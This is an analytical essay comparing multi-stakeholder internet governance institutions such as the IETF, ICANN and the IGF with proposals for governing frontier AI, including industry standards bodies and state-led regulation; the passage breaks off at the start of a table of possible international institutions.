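# Multi-stakeholder internet governance as a model for advanced AI, and where the EU and the US differ

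## How multi-stakeholder internet governance works

Internet governance covers the rules and shared arrangements that let many thousands of separately owned networks work as one internet. States make some of those rules, but non-profit bodies outside government run most of what all the networks need in common: domain names, numeric addresses and technical standards. Companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments take part in those bodies in their own right, which is usually called multi-stakeholder governance. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes the internet's voluntary technical standards and is open to anyone. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates domain names and the top level of internet addressing. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a United Nations discussion forum where all these groups can speak but do not negotiate binding text.

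Some people who work on AI policy see these bodies as a model for governing advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them. Agents are programs that use such a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. The newest of these models are also called frontier models. Whether the internet's arrangements could work for advanced AI depends on what each body does, who makes the final decisions in it and why anyone follows them.

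### The Tunis definition

Governments still use the definition of internet governance that they agreed on in Tunis in November 2005. The World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) defines it as the development and application of "shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures, and programmes" that shape the internet's growth and use. Governments, the private sector and civil society do this "in their respective roles". The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU (2013), traces the wording to a UN Working Group on Internet Governance. Ministers reaffirmed the definition in December 2025 in the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), which concluded WSIS+20, the twenty-year review of the summit.

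The phrase about respective roles matters a great deal because the next paragraph of the Agenda assigns those roles unevenly. States have "policy authority" over public policy questions, as a sovereign right. Companies have an important role in the technical and economic fields, and civil society has one too, "especially at community level". The technical community, meaning the engineers, operators and standards bodies that build and run the shared systems, has no separate role, though the summit recognised its contribution within the other groups. A government that favours state control can read this as leaving technical operation to companies and policy to ministries, while a company or a user group can cite the definition, in which all three groups make the rules. The text supports both readings, which is presumably why everyone could accept it.

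Multilateral and multi-stakeholder governance differ over who decides. Under multilateral governance, as at a treaty conference, only states decide, though they may consult others first. Under multi-stakeholder governance, a ministry, a company engineer and a users' association can each propose text and object to it, and if there is a vote, non-state groups can vote too. The World Summit on the Information Society used the language of both models. Its Agenda calls for the international management of the internet to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", but credits the private sector with leading day-to-day operations, under arrangements that "have worked effectively". It also calls for "enhanced cooperation" so that governments can deal with international public policy for the internet on an equal footing, while staying out of routine technical matters. The reference to equal footing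 was pointed in 2005, because only the US government held a contract over the top of the domain name system.

The main official statements in favour of multi-stakeholder governance are multilateral documents. States adopted both the Tunis text and the 2025 text. They adopted the 2025 text under the General Assembly's rules of procedure, after welcoming "inputs" from everyone else.

### How the IETF writes a standard

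The IETF has no formal membership and gives no seats to states. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and people take part as individuals, even when an employer pays their way. TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts the connection between a browser and a website, followed the usual path. The working group posted its first draft in April 2014. Participants argued over it by email and at meetings, the editor revised it, and the cycle went on through 28 drafts. When the chairs judged that the group had finished, they passed the text to the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), the panel of senior engineers that approves IETF documents. The IESG put it to the whole IETF in a "last call" for comments and approved it in March 2018. The IETF published it that August as RFC 8446. (RFC stands for "request for comments", a name that has outlived its accuracy.)

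The working group settled the text by rough consensus rather than majority vote. A group reaches rough consensus when it has dealt with the serious objections, even if some people still disagree. Resnick (2014) explained the reasoning in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*, partly because he thought the IETF was sliding towards majority voting. At meetings, a chair may ask those in favour of a proposal to hum, and then those against. The noise roughly shows how strong each side is without producing a number that anyone could treat as a result. The chair then asks the objectors for their reasons.

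Rough consensus depends on whether the group has answered those reasons. The same IETF document requires, in a section heading, that all issues be "addressed, but not necessarily accommodated". Resnick concluded that a hundred people in favour and five against may fall short of rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody has dealt with. He also concluded that five in favour and a hundred against may be enough if the hundred are repeating a point that the group has already considered and answered. This second rule also protects a working group against a company that sends many people to back its position.

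The TLS group faced an objection of this kind from some banks and data-centre operators, who wanted to keep an older method of exchanging keys because it let them decrypt and inspect traffic inside their own networks. The group discussed the request at length, but the operators could not block the standard. The group left the method out because it would also let anyone who later obtained a server's key read old traffic.

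The chair of an IETF working group decides when the group has reached consensus. The online guide *How the IETF works* points to RFC 2418, the IETF's rules for working groups, under which 51 per cent of a group is too little for consensus, 99 per cent is more than enough, and the chair judges everything in between. A participant who thinks the chair is wrong can appeal to the IESG and beyond it. This process relies heavily on the chair's fairness and technical judgement, more than a vote would.

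Resnick's text went through the final stages in public, although it was an informational document that did not come from a working group. The IESG's *Last Call* (2013) invited comments on draft 05 until 4 November 2013. The IESG's *Document Action* (2014) announced the approval of draft 07 the following April, and the document was published in June. It took more than seven months to go from last call to publication, even though it was short, dealt with the IETF's own habits, and had no software depending on it.

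IETF standards are voluntary. The IETF has no inspectors or penalties, and a company may ignore RFC 8446, the standard that defines TLS 1.3. Networks and software makers adopt IETF standards mainly because they want to exchange data with others who have adopted them. The IETF likes engineers to implement a standard before it is final, because they find many of its faults by building it. Browser makers, for example, tried drafts of TLS 1.3 on live traffic before the final text existed.

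### How ICANN makes a policy

ICANN's rules are binding, unlike the IETF's, because ICANN has contracts with the companies that run and sell domain names. Its procedure is therefore more formal. The policy for new top-level domains (endings such as .com or .shop) went through every step.

ICANN opened a large application round for such endings in 2012. In June 2014 the council of its Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), the part of ICANN that makes policy for these domains, set up a group to review what had gone well and badly. A formal policy process starts with an issue report. Under ICANN's *GNSO Policy Development Process*, the Board, the council or an advisory committee may request one, and the council did so in 2015. The GNSO's *Policy Briefing* (2021) lists the remaining steps: public comment on a preliminary issue report, a final issue report, a working group, more public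 comment, a final report, a council vote, another round of comment and a Board vote.

Staff delivered the final issue report on 4 December 2015, and the council opened the process thirteen days later. It adopted the working group's charter on 21 January 2016 and called for volunteers within a week, according to ICANN's *New gTLD Subsequent Procedures PDP Home*. Anyone could join, and more than 200 people from many parts of the ICANN community did, according to Petillion's (2021) report to the council, *New gTLD Subsequent Procedures PDP WG Final Report*. Kirsch (2024), in *New gTLD Subsequent Procedures PDP Working Group delivered its Final Report. Finally*, counted 213 meetings. The group took public comments on an initial report, two supplements to it and a draft of the final report, and finished the final report in January 2021.

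That report covered 41 topics and contained more than 300 recommendations and other outputs (ICANN, 2021). Each carried a label showing how much agreement it had. The working group could not agree on "closed generics", where one company would keep a common word such as .book for its own use. Two recommendations on auctions between rival applicants had strong support but significant opposition. In February 2021 the GNSO council approved nearly everything else by a supermajority and left those three items out. The GNSO does vote, but in this case it voted after the working group had sought consensus, and the council did not use its majority to push through the contested items.

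Because the council had backed the recommendations by a supermajority, ICANN's Bylaws required the Board to adopt them unless more than two-thirds of its voting directors, meaning at least eleven of the sixteen, found them against the best interests of ICANN or its community. In March 2023 the Board told staff to prepare the new round. The draft text in ICANN's *GAC Communique Drafting (5 of 6)* (2026) gave its opening as April 2026, almost twelve years after the first discussion group. When an applicant signs a contract to run a new ending, the relevant rules become obligations under that contract.

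### How governments take part in ICANN

Governments sit on ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee (GAC), which can raise a matter with the Board at any time. Its members may also comment earlier in the policy process, but they often struggle to keep pace. Shortly before the council vote of February 2021, Ismail (2021), the committee's chair, could pass on only informal reactions from some members because governments were still reviewing the report.

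The Bylaws, as ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) quotes them, require the Board to take the committee's advice on public policy into account and to give reasons if it intends not to follow it. If no member of the committee formally objects to the advice, it counts as "consensus advice", and the Board can reject it only by a vote of at least 60 per cent, or ten of its sixteen directors. The Board and the committee must then try in good faith to find "a mutually acceptable solution". If they fail, the Board may go ahead, but as ICANN (2024) explains, it must state in its final decision why it did not follow the advice. The 60 per cent threshold dates from the 2016 reforms, and its text is in ICANN's *Annex 11* (2016).

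Two pieces of advice from June 2024 went through this process. Both concerned a programme to support applicants for new top-level domains, which had resources for 45 of them. The committee wanted ICANN to choose the recipients at the end of a twelve-month window, because first come, first served would favour people who already knew ICANN and needed no translations. It also wanted community members, including governments, to help evaluate the applications. ICANN's *GAC Advice* (2024) records the Board's objections of 29 July. The Board said that waiting until the end would give successful applicants less time to prepare their domain bids and would not settle how to choose among them. It also said that community evaluators would bring conflicts of interest and lawsuits, so an independent panel should evaluate the applications. The Board and the committee met on 16 September and exchanged letters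 in October. On 24 October the Board accepted a compromise on the timing and rejected the advice on evaluators.

Another dispute, over auctions, took longer and ended in a compromise. When two applicants want the same ending, ICANN can auction it as a last resort. In June 2023 the governments' committee advised the Board to avoid such auctions between commercial and non-commercial applicants, because the non-commercial ones would usually have less money, and suggested drawing lots instead. The Board thought it could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of applicant and that a lottery might be illegal. After consultation and a wider community discussion, it kept the auctions but let each applicant name a replacement ending in advance, so that fewer would compete for the same one. The committee representing individual internet users later advised the Board on these replacements. Sinha (2025),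 who chairs the Board, replied that each application could name only one replacement, in line with the compromise with governments.

BTW Media's *GAC advice and the governmental veto that is not called one* describes this as pressure that resembles a veto without being one. The Board can refuse. In 2011, before the 60 per cent rule existed, it approved the .XXX domain over government objections by nine votes to three, with four abstentions. But refusing takes months of consultation and loses some diplomatic goodwill, and the states that lose can still legislate at home. Deferring is also risky. When the Board stopped Amazon's application for .AMAZON in 2014 on the committee's advice, an independent panel told it to look again and judge the merits for itself, and in 2019 the Board let the application proceed. "Pressure" seems the right word for these cases. It is much harder to know how often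 staff drop an idea early because they expect governments to object, since no vote records it.

### The IANA functions and the end of the US contract

Besides its policy work, ICANN is responsible for the IANA functions, named after the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority, which consist of keeping the internet's central records. One is the root zone, the master list computers use to find .com, .fr and every other top-level domain. Another lists the blocks of numeric addresses held by each of the five regional registries, which pass addresses on to network operators. The rest are lists of codes used in IETF standards, kept so that different programs interpret the same number in the same way. The work is clerical, but there must be only one version of each record. If two organisations kept rival root zones, the same web address could lead to two different places.

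The US government paid for the research that led to the internet, and for years a single computer scientist, Jon Postel, kept many of these records under government contracts. ICANN was founded in 1998 to make the arrangement more permanent, and from 2000 it did the work under a contract with the US Department of Commerce. Under that contract, the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had to confirm that ICANN had followed its procedures before the company that maintained the root zone file could enter a change. NTIA used this power sparingly, but other governments disliked that it existed.

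In March 2014 NTIA announced that it meant to give up this role and asked ICANN to convene the parties who would design a replacement. NTIA required the plan to have broad support and to keep the system secure and open, and it would not accept a replacement run by governments or an intergovernmental organisation. Working groups spent two years on the plan. The contract lapsed at the end of September 2016, after a court refused a last-minute request by four US states to stop it.

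No government took NTIA's place. An ICANN affiliate called Public Technical Identifiers now does the daily work, under agreements that make it accountable to the users of the records: the IETF for protocol codes, the regional registries for addresses and the domain name community for the root. The *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* provide for regular reviews of the naming work and a separation process through which the community could move it to another operator. The same reforms allowed ICANN's constituent groups, acting together, to reject its budget and remove its directors, although critics doubt that this makes ICANN accountable to people outside its own community.

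The US government backed ICANN for its first eighteen years, and ICANN has operated without a US government contract for the ten years since. Most of its record therefore doesn't show that private coordination works without state backing.

### A forum that decides nothing

The IGF came out of the same Tunis bargain. Governments that wanted more say over the internet got a new UN body, but it was guaranteed to have no power over the existing institutions, which other governments wanted to leave alone. The World Summit on the Information Society gave it a mandate to discuss public policy, share good practice, identify emerging issues and, "where appropriate, make recommendations". It would have no oversight function or role in technical operations, and its outputs would not be binding. It first met in Athens in 2006.

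The IGF's yearly meeting consists of panels and workshops where ministers, network operators and digital rights campaigners may sit together. An advisory group drawn from all stakeholder groups helps plan the programme. Between meetings, smaller groups work on single topics and write non-binding reports that anyone may use. The UN General Assembly counts more than 170 national, regional and youth forums modelled on the IGF. Any influence the IGF has comes from people who meet there and then act elsewhere, so it is hard to measure.

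The forum's mandate was also temporary until 2025. It first ran for five years, and the General Assembly renewed it for five more and then for ten. The WSIS+20 outcome of 17 December 2025 made the IGF a permanent forum of the United Nations, with a continuing secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Funding was less certain. Ministers asked for stable staffing and resources and invited the Secretary-General to propose how to pay for them. They also asked the forum to set up a dialogue among governments, with other groups taking part, and to report its results to UN bodies, but they gave it no new decision-making power. They said that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", and this time they listed the technical community among those who take part. In the same paragraph they reaffirmed the Tunis provisions on enhanced cooperation,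 so the dispute over the role of states continues. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that the Assembly adopted the text by consensus despite substantive disagreements and set the next review for 2035.

The ministers welcomed a separate Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, rather than giving the IGF responsibility for AI. They also noted the work under way to set up an international scientific panel on AI.

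### Four different jobs

The institutions that make up "the internet model" do four different jobs, and the best way to tell these apart is by what happens to someone who ignores the result.

ICANN and the IANA functions allocate unique resources. In most places a company can legally set up its own top-level domain without them, but almost nobody's computer will find it. The IETF writes standards. A company that doesn't follow them can't easily exchange data with everyone else, though it may decide that the loss is worth it. The IGF hosts discussion and makes no decisions, so a company has nothing to comply with.

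Anyone who registers a name under .com or a similar ending agrees by contract to a procedure for settling disputes. A trademark owner can complain to an outside panel, which can order the transfer of a name that was registered and used in bad faith. The losing side can still go to court. A separate procedure, the Independent Review Process, lets outsiders challenge ICANN itself. The Gulf Cooperation Council, a group of Arab states, used it against the proposed domain .PERSIANGULF, and ICANN (2018) accepted the review panel's recommendation that the application should not proceed.

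These reviews test whether ICANN followed its own Bylaws. The domain seller Namecheap brought a case after ICANN dropped price limits for .ORG and .INFO. ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) of 10 November record the panel's findings that ICANN had not decided openly and transparently, and that the Board should have made the decision rather than the staff. Namecheap lost on other claims, including one of discrimination, and the panel did not set a price.

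## The case for extending the model to AI

People from the internet's own institutions make the fullest case for governing AI much like the internet. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy at Aarhus University, describes their position in *Developments in the internet governance environment April to June 2026* (2026), a review for DENIC, the registry that runs Germany's .de domain. They hold that AI would not exist without the internet, so the principles for running the internet essentially apply to AI too. They accept that AI brings new problems and that the principles need further work, but see no need to "reinvent the wheel". Kleinwächter contrasts them with a second camp, closer to business and computer science, which thinks AI needs its own principles.

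He has taken a side in this debate himself, arguing at a European meeting in May 2026 against treating AI governance as separate from internet governance, according to Digital Watch's *EuroDIG 2026 discusses implementation challenges after WSIS+20 review* (2026).

The case for extending the model to AI must rest on the content of its principles and on whether the reasons for them hold for AI. AI's dependence on the internet is only weak support, because AI also depends on electricity, and that does not make the rules of the power grid a guide to governing it.

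### The NETmundial principles

Kleinwächter's first camp takes its principles from NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo in April 2014. The US government had announced a month earlier that it would give up its role in the IANA functions. At the meeting, governments, companies, engineers, academics and civil society groups discussed what should come next, working from more than 180 written contributions. They agreed on a non-binding statement, NETmundial (2014), which the US delegation welcomed in a statement on NTIA's website.

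Half of the principles concern how to make decisions. NETmundial's *Internet Governance Process Principles* (2014) lists ten of these. The table below applies each to an imaginary body that writes tests for frontier models and decides whether a model has passed.

| Principle | What the 2014 text asks for | What the AI testing body would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Multistakeholder | Meaningful participation by all groups, including academics and users, in roles that vary with the issue | Seat governments, developers, outside researchers, civil society and users, and vary the mix: more biologists for a bioweapons test, more job applicants for a hiring test |
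| Open and consensus-driven | Balanced participation from around the world, and consensus as far as possible | Let outsiders propose and dispute tests, and answer serious objections before adopting one |
| Transparent | Decisions that are easy to understand, under documented procedures | Publish how it chooses tests and pass marks, and explain each result |
| Accountable | Independent checks, review and redress | Allow an outside appeal by a developer whose model failed, or by people harmed by a model that passed |
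| Inclusive and equitable | Bottom-up processes that put no group at a disadvantage | Take topics from all participants, including those who contribute no money |
| Distributed | A decentralised system of many bodies | Leave some of the testing to national institutes, universities and private auditors |
| Collaborative | Cooperation that reflects everyone's interests | Get rival developers to share test methods and reports of accidents |
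| Meaningful participation | A way in for anyone affected, with help for newcomers and developing countries | Pay for translation, travel and access to the models under test |
| Access and low barriers | Affordable, high-quality internet access for all | Check that its rules do not price poorer countries out of using advanced AI |
| Agility | Forward-looking, technology-neutral policies on internet services | Write rules about what a model can do, whatever its design, and revise them often |

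The last two are loose adaptations, because the originals are about access to the internet. Including "anyone affected" was already an ambitious goal in 2014. For AI, the phrase covers almost everybody, including people who have never used a model but have had a job application screened by one. Full transparency would also make some tests unreliable, since a developer who knew the questions could train a model to answer them.

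The other half of the statement sets out values, some of which carry over to AI more easily than others. A commitment to human rights would require an AI body to look at surveillance and privacy, and one to linguistic diversity would require tests in many languages. Security and resilience apply to AI with little change. The statement also calls for open standards settled by rough consensus, which would suit the protocols that AI agents use to exchange messages. Its call for an unfragmented network with one common set of identifiers has no obvious counterpart in AI, because two models can work well without sharing anything like a root zone. The statement also supports limits on the liability of intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's content, but it is unclear whether an AI developer is an intermediary, because a model composes its own answers.

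"Permissionless innovation" is the hardest value to transfer. It means that anyone can launch a new internet service without asking permission, and under the statement, internet governance must continue to allow it. A rule that a model must pass a test before release would require developers to ask permission. Supporters could apply the rule only to the most capable models, but permissionless innovation would then exclude the models that most need governing.

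A follow-up meeting ten years later extended the process principles beyond the internet. NETmundial+10 (2024) applies them to "Internet governance and digital policy processes", and says of the problems facing both that "no stakeholder can handle these challenges alone".

### What the case depends on

One argument for a multi-stakeholder body is that it should write better rules than a ministry or a company would alone, because it brings together people who know different things. Developers know how they trained a model and can see how customers use it. Outside researchers find faults that the developers missed or did not want to look for. Patients, teachers and rejected job applicants learn what happens when people rely on a model's answers.

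This argument works only if participants share what they know. IETF engineers can check a proposal by building it themselves, but almost nobody outside the leading companies can build a frontier model, so the other participants would depend on what its developer chose to disclose. A regulator with the legal power to demand documents might learn more about the model than a multi-stakeholder body would, but probably less about its effects, because the regulator would hear mainly from the people it thought to ask.

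Some supporters care more about giving people a say than about drawing on their expertise. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objects that a few executives and officials are making the important decisions in private, and wants any new structure to be representative, transparent and accountable. She cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. These figures are evidence that the public disagrees with current policy, but they don't show whether seats on a standards body would represent the public better than a legislature does.

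Supporters also expect companies to follow rules more faithfully if they helped to write them. A company that takes part can point out unworkable requirements, and would look foolish if it later called the result unfair. The browser makers who worked on TLS 1.3 went on to use it, which seems to support this, but they needed a common protocol in any case. This was a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by making the same choice, so companies largely keep to the agreed choice without outside enforcement. A limit on dangerous AI capabilities would pose a restraint problem, in which everyone gains if all hold back, but each company gains by breaking the agreement. The argument therefore depends on companies following a rule that costs them money because they helped to write it, and on all the companies that matter taking part.

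Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, makes the third argument, which is about jurisdiction, in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). He writes that communities and nations have to deal with data centres, lost jobs and discrimination, while the companies behind these effects operate "beyond any single jurisdiction". If no government can reach these companies everywhere, governments need a shared process that includes the companies.

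Whether that premise is true depends on the government. On 12 June 2026 the United States put export controls on Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off worldwide to comply, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Washington restored access within weeks. France or Brazil could not have forced a worldwide shutdown. The argument is therefore strong for most countries but fairly weak for the United States, where the leading developers are based.

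Even where the premise holds, it supports international cooperation of some kind, which could be a treaty among states. To justify multi-stakeholder governance, supporters must also argue that states acting alone would be too slow, too divided or too poorly informed. NETmundial did not resolve the matter and listed both jurisdiction and the meaning of "equal footing" for further discussion.

### Liaisons with the UN's AI panel

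The more modest of two recent proposals came from the European Dialogue on Internet Governance (EuroDIG), a regional forum modelled on the IGF, which met in Brussels on 26 and 27 May 2026. At the end of each session, rapporteurs presented draft messages, took comments and looked for rough consensus, and the organisers later refined the wording (EuroDIG, 2026).

One message in EuroDIG's *WSIS+20 Review Outcomes and the Path to Implementation* (2026) proposes liaisons between the IGF's advisory group and the UN's new scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence for governments. The aim is to "resolve confusion about AI governance". The message credits WSIS+20 with establishing the panel, but the General Assembly had already established it in a separate resolution.

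A liaison attends another body's meetings and carries information both ways. Kleinwächter describes these liaisons as "non-voting", but the EuroDIG message does not include that word. Internet institutions already use liaisons. The IETF, for example, has one on ICANN's Board who can speak but not vote. In 2014, NETmundial recommended formal liaisons among internet bodies.

The advisory group and the panel each have 40 members but little else in common. According to DENIC's review, one panel member has an internet governance background, co-chair Maria Ressa, who also co-chaired the IGF's Leadership Panel. Kleinwächter finds a similar shortage of AI expertise at the IGF, although an IGF policy network has worked on AI since 2023.

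Liaisons would cost little and give neither body any new power. The panel might hear earlier about problems that the IGF's national and regional forums had noticed, and the forums might get better evidence to discuss. Nothing would change for an AI company deciding whether to release a model. Even so, the IGF's advisory group put off discussing the idea when it met in Nairobi in late June.

### The standards body proposed at Évian

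AI executives made a much larger proposal to heads of government on 17 June 2026, when about a dozen of them joined a closed lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international forum to set accepted testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks. "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," he told the leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic concentrated on security. According to a source cited by The Next Web, he wanted countries to cooperate on access to frontier models and on a chip trade that excluded China.

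OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that creating standards would help countries secure "continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). By contrast, anyone may read and use the IETF's standards. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead, but the lunch discussion produced no binding commitments.

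Wheeler replied two weeks later. He thought the offer "obviously self-serving" and advised the G7 to accept it with two amendments. First, government and civil society must set the standards with the companies, and governments must oversee the whole process. Second, the standards must be enforceable, because he considered a standard that companies may ignore "only a suggestion".

AI companies already cooperate on technical standards, such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools. Wheeler would also shift the focus to the companies' conduct in the market: letting other developers connect to their systems, keeping computing power open to competitors and submitting to audits. His proposal targets market power much more than the cyberattacks and biological weapons that worried Amodei.

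Wheeler cites two financial bodies as examples of enforcement. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write rules against money laundering, and it can blacklist countries that fall short. The Basel Committee wrote the Basel III capital rules for banks after the 2008 financial crisis, and national regulators enforce them. Both are good evidence that international standards can have force without a new treaty. But their members are governments, central banks and bank supervisors. Banks and civil society groups have no seats, so neither body has the membership Wheeler wants.

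Wheeler may also have misread what the companies wanted. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", which Wheeler takes as a plea against conflicting national rules. Axios reports that Amodei meant democracies should stay together against authoritarian governments. If so, Anthropic may need uniform rules less than Wheeler supposes, and governments may have less to bargain with.

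Hassabis set out a more detailed plan in July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He proposes a body based on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. Smaller models from start-ups and universities would be exempt, which would preserve some permissionless innovation. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

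This meets much of Wheeler's second amendment, at least inside the United States. It includes government oversight but specifies no seats for civil society. Hassabis does write that AI's wider economic and philosophical questions "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone", but he separates those questions from testing.

The companies have since moved further from Wheeler's terms. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) described reports that the three would go ahead without government oversight, after a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration. They had not said what enforcement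 powers the body would have.

### Institutions or principles

Supporters of the internet model disagree about how much of it to copy. EuroDIG wants to use existing institutions and advises in its messages against "new processes and parallel structures". Thibaut Kleiner of the European Commission told the Brussels meeting that having many competing forums lets the best-resourced participants dominate. He proposed "policy labs" within the IGF, where all the stakeholder groups would work on a concrete problem such as AI governance. The IGF is already moving toward this, with AI as one of the four subjects for its new policy networks.

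Others would keep the principles but build something new. The Internet Governance Forum workshop *Applying Two Decades of Multistakeholder Governance to AI* (2025) set out to draw on twenty years of experience but held that some features of AI "need new approaches". It also favoured keeping the Global Dialogue on AI Governance independent of the conference held alongside it. Wheeler's amended standards body would also be new.

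Another disagreement is over whether one body should do the work. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Wyckoff (2025) argues for expanding a network of many organisations because he thinks only a distributed system can keep up with AI. This matches the NETmundial principle of distributed governance. Hassabis would give a single body the power to define what counts as a frontier model and set the tests, though he would encourage outside auditors to help.

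None of these proposals would create an ICANN for AI, and AI has no root zone for such a body to manage. This matters little to people who want to adopt only the model's principles. Those who want to reuse its institutions have turned mainly to the IGF, which cannot impose binding rules on companies.

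## The case for state-led AI institutions

Other people who work on AI policy think AI differs too much from the internet for the internet's institutions to serve as a model. Many of them want governments to lead instead, through new international bodies if necessary. But Charles Mok, who has argued at length against copying ICANN, does not want governments in charge either.

### Why the internet was unusual

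Mok is a trustee of the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development, and once chaired the ICANN group that represents individual users in Asia and the Pacific. In early 2026, in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he replied to a writer who wanted to align the two fields. He thinks internet governance works fairly well but grew out of conditions that nobody can now reproduce.

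Mok uses a Chinese saying about the right time, the right place and the right people to describe the conditions in which internet governance institutions formed. They took shape in the United States as a research network was becoming commercial, and the US government wanted to hand over the administration of the central resources. Engineers such as Jon Postel and Vint Cerf had been arguing on mailing lists since the 1980s about how to run the network. In Mok's view, AI starts from a different position because large companies and governments already dominate it.

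Mok also points to funding. Because domain names need a single register, whoever keeps it can charge for each name. Some of that money goes to ICANN every year and helps fund open meetings and training for newcomers. An AI body would have no names to sell. It could charge developers for testing their models, and the body that Hassabis proposes would be funded mainly by industry. But a registry pays ICANN because it cannot get into the root zone without a contract, whereas a developer can release a model without paying anyone, unless a law prevents it. Secure funding for an AI body would therefore probably depend on a state.

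In his best-known line, he writes that people once aspired to "one world, one Internet" and asks whether any sane person wants "one world, one AI". Most users and governments would rather have several competing systems. He notes that "internet sovereignty" makes people think of shutdowns and fragmentation, while most countries see "AI sovereignty" as a way to protect their autonomy, languages and cultures.

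This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the internet required everyone to share an addressing system but not a search engine, and a world with many AI models could still share one set of safety tests. But Mok is right that the pressure to join would be lower. A network operator that used a rival root zone would lose contact with much of the world at once, while a country that ignored a shared safety test would notice no difference until something went wrong.

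In a comment under the article on 7 March 2026, Mok himself concludes that ICANN cannot be the model for AI governance, but that AI governance should still become more multi-stakeholder. He complains that the US and Chinese approaches both leave civil society without a voice, and that governments use AI summits to attract investment. He wants to move power away from both large companies and large governments, but admits he does not know how.

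### Data, algorithms and chips

The second camp in Kleinwächter's account wants new principles for AI, partly because AI and the internet depend on different resources. As DENIC reports the argument, the internet's critical resources are names and addresses, which somebody has to coordinate, while AI's are data and algorithms, which by their nature escape global coordination. Two companies can train models on the same text, or use the same published algorithm, without interfering with each other, so engineers don't need an equivalent of IANA for algorithms.

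Cerf, who helped design the internet's basic protocols, shares part of this view. At the IGF's 2024 meeting, he said that AI and the internet were fundamentally different technologies and needed different governance, according to Digital Watch's *DC-CIV & DC-NN*. Other speakers replied that values such as transparency and accountability could carry over to AI governance. In 2025, Cerf called the two technologies "different beasts" but also pointed to new protocols that let AI agents work with one another, according to Digital Watch's *WS #187 Bridging Internet AI Governance From Theory to Practice* (2025).

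The camp's list of critical resources leaves out chips. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of computing power, and a chip, unlike a data set, can be in only one place at a time. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, note that a small number of countries hold most of the cloud computing industry and the chip supply chain. Governments can therefore count chips and withhold them. This control works best on the newest models and weakens with time, because the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years, by the estimates the paper cites.

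### What only states can do

Suppose outside researchers suspect that a new model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the developer disagrees. A body without legal powers can ask for the developer's internal test results and publish its concerns, but a government can demand the results, forbid the release and cut off the developer's supply of chips.

Governments have begun to use all of these powers. California, New York and Illinois have passed disclosure laws. According to Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), all three require published safety frameworks with risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, and Illinois also requires independent audits. The US order of June 2026 that made Anthropic withdraw two models showed that a state can stop a release. Soon afterwards, OpenAI agreed to offer its GPT-5.6 models first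 to government-approved partners, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales of certain AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China.

OpenAI now accepts much of the case for public authority. In July Lehane wrote that democratic governments should make the critical decisions, "not solely" the companies. He went further in September in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He called the present system, in which the leading companies largely set their own rules, "private governance" and asked Congress for mandatory safety requirements. Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026) treated this as a reversal.

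It is less clear how much power OpenAI would give the state. Its June blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would require the most capable models to be tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that evaluates AI models under agreements with their developers. But CAISI's role would be to recommend safeguards, "not to approve or block deployments", as quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. By September, OpenAI also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the blueprint, because it would replace US state laws on the same risks with one federal rule.

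### Four models for an international institution

National laws stop at the border, but people almost anywhere can use a model or be harmed by its misuse. Ho and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, identified eight functions that international institutions would have to perform in response, from safety research to control of chips and other inputs. They grouped most of these functions into four possible institutions.

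| Institution | What it would do | Existing bodies it resembles | Where non-state members fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on opportunities and risks | The UN's climate panel, the IPCC | Scientists write the assessments for governments |
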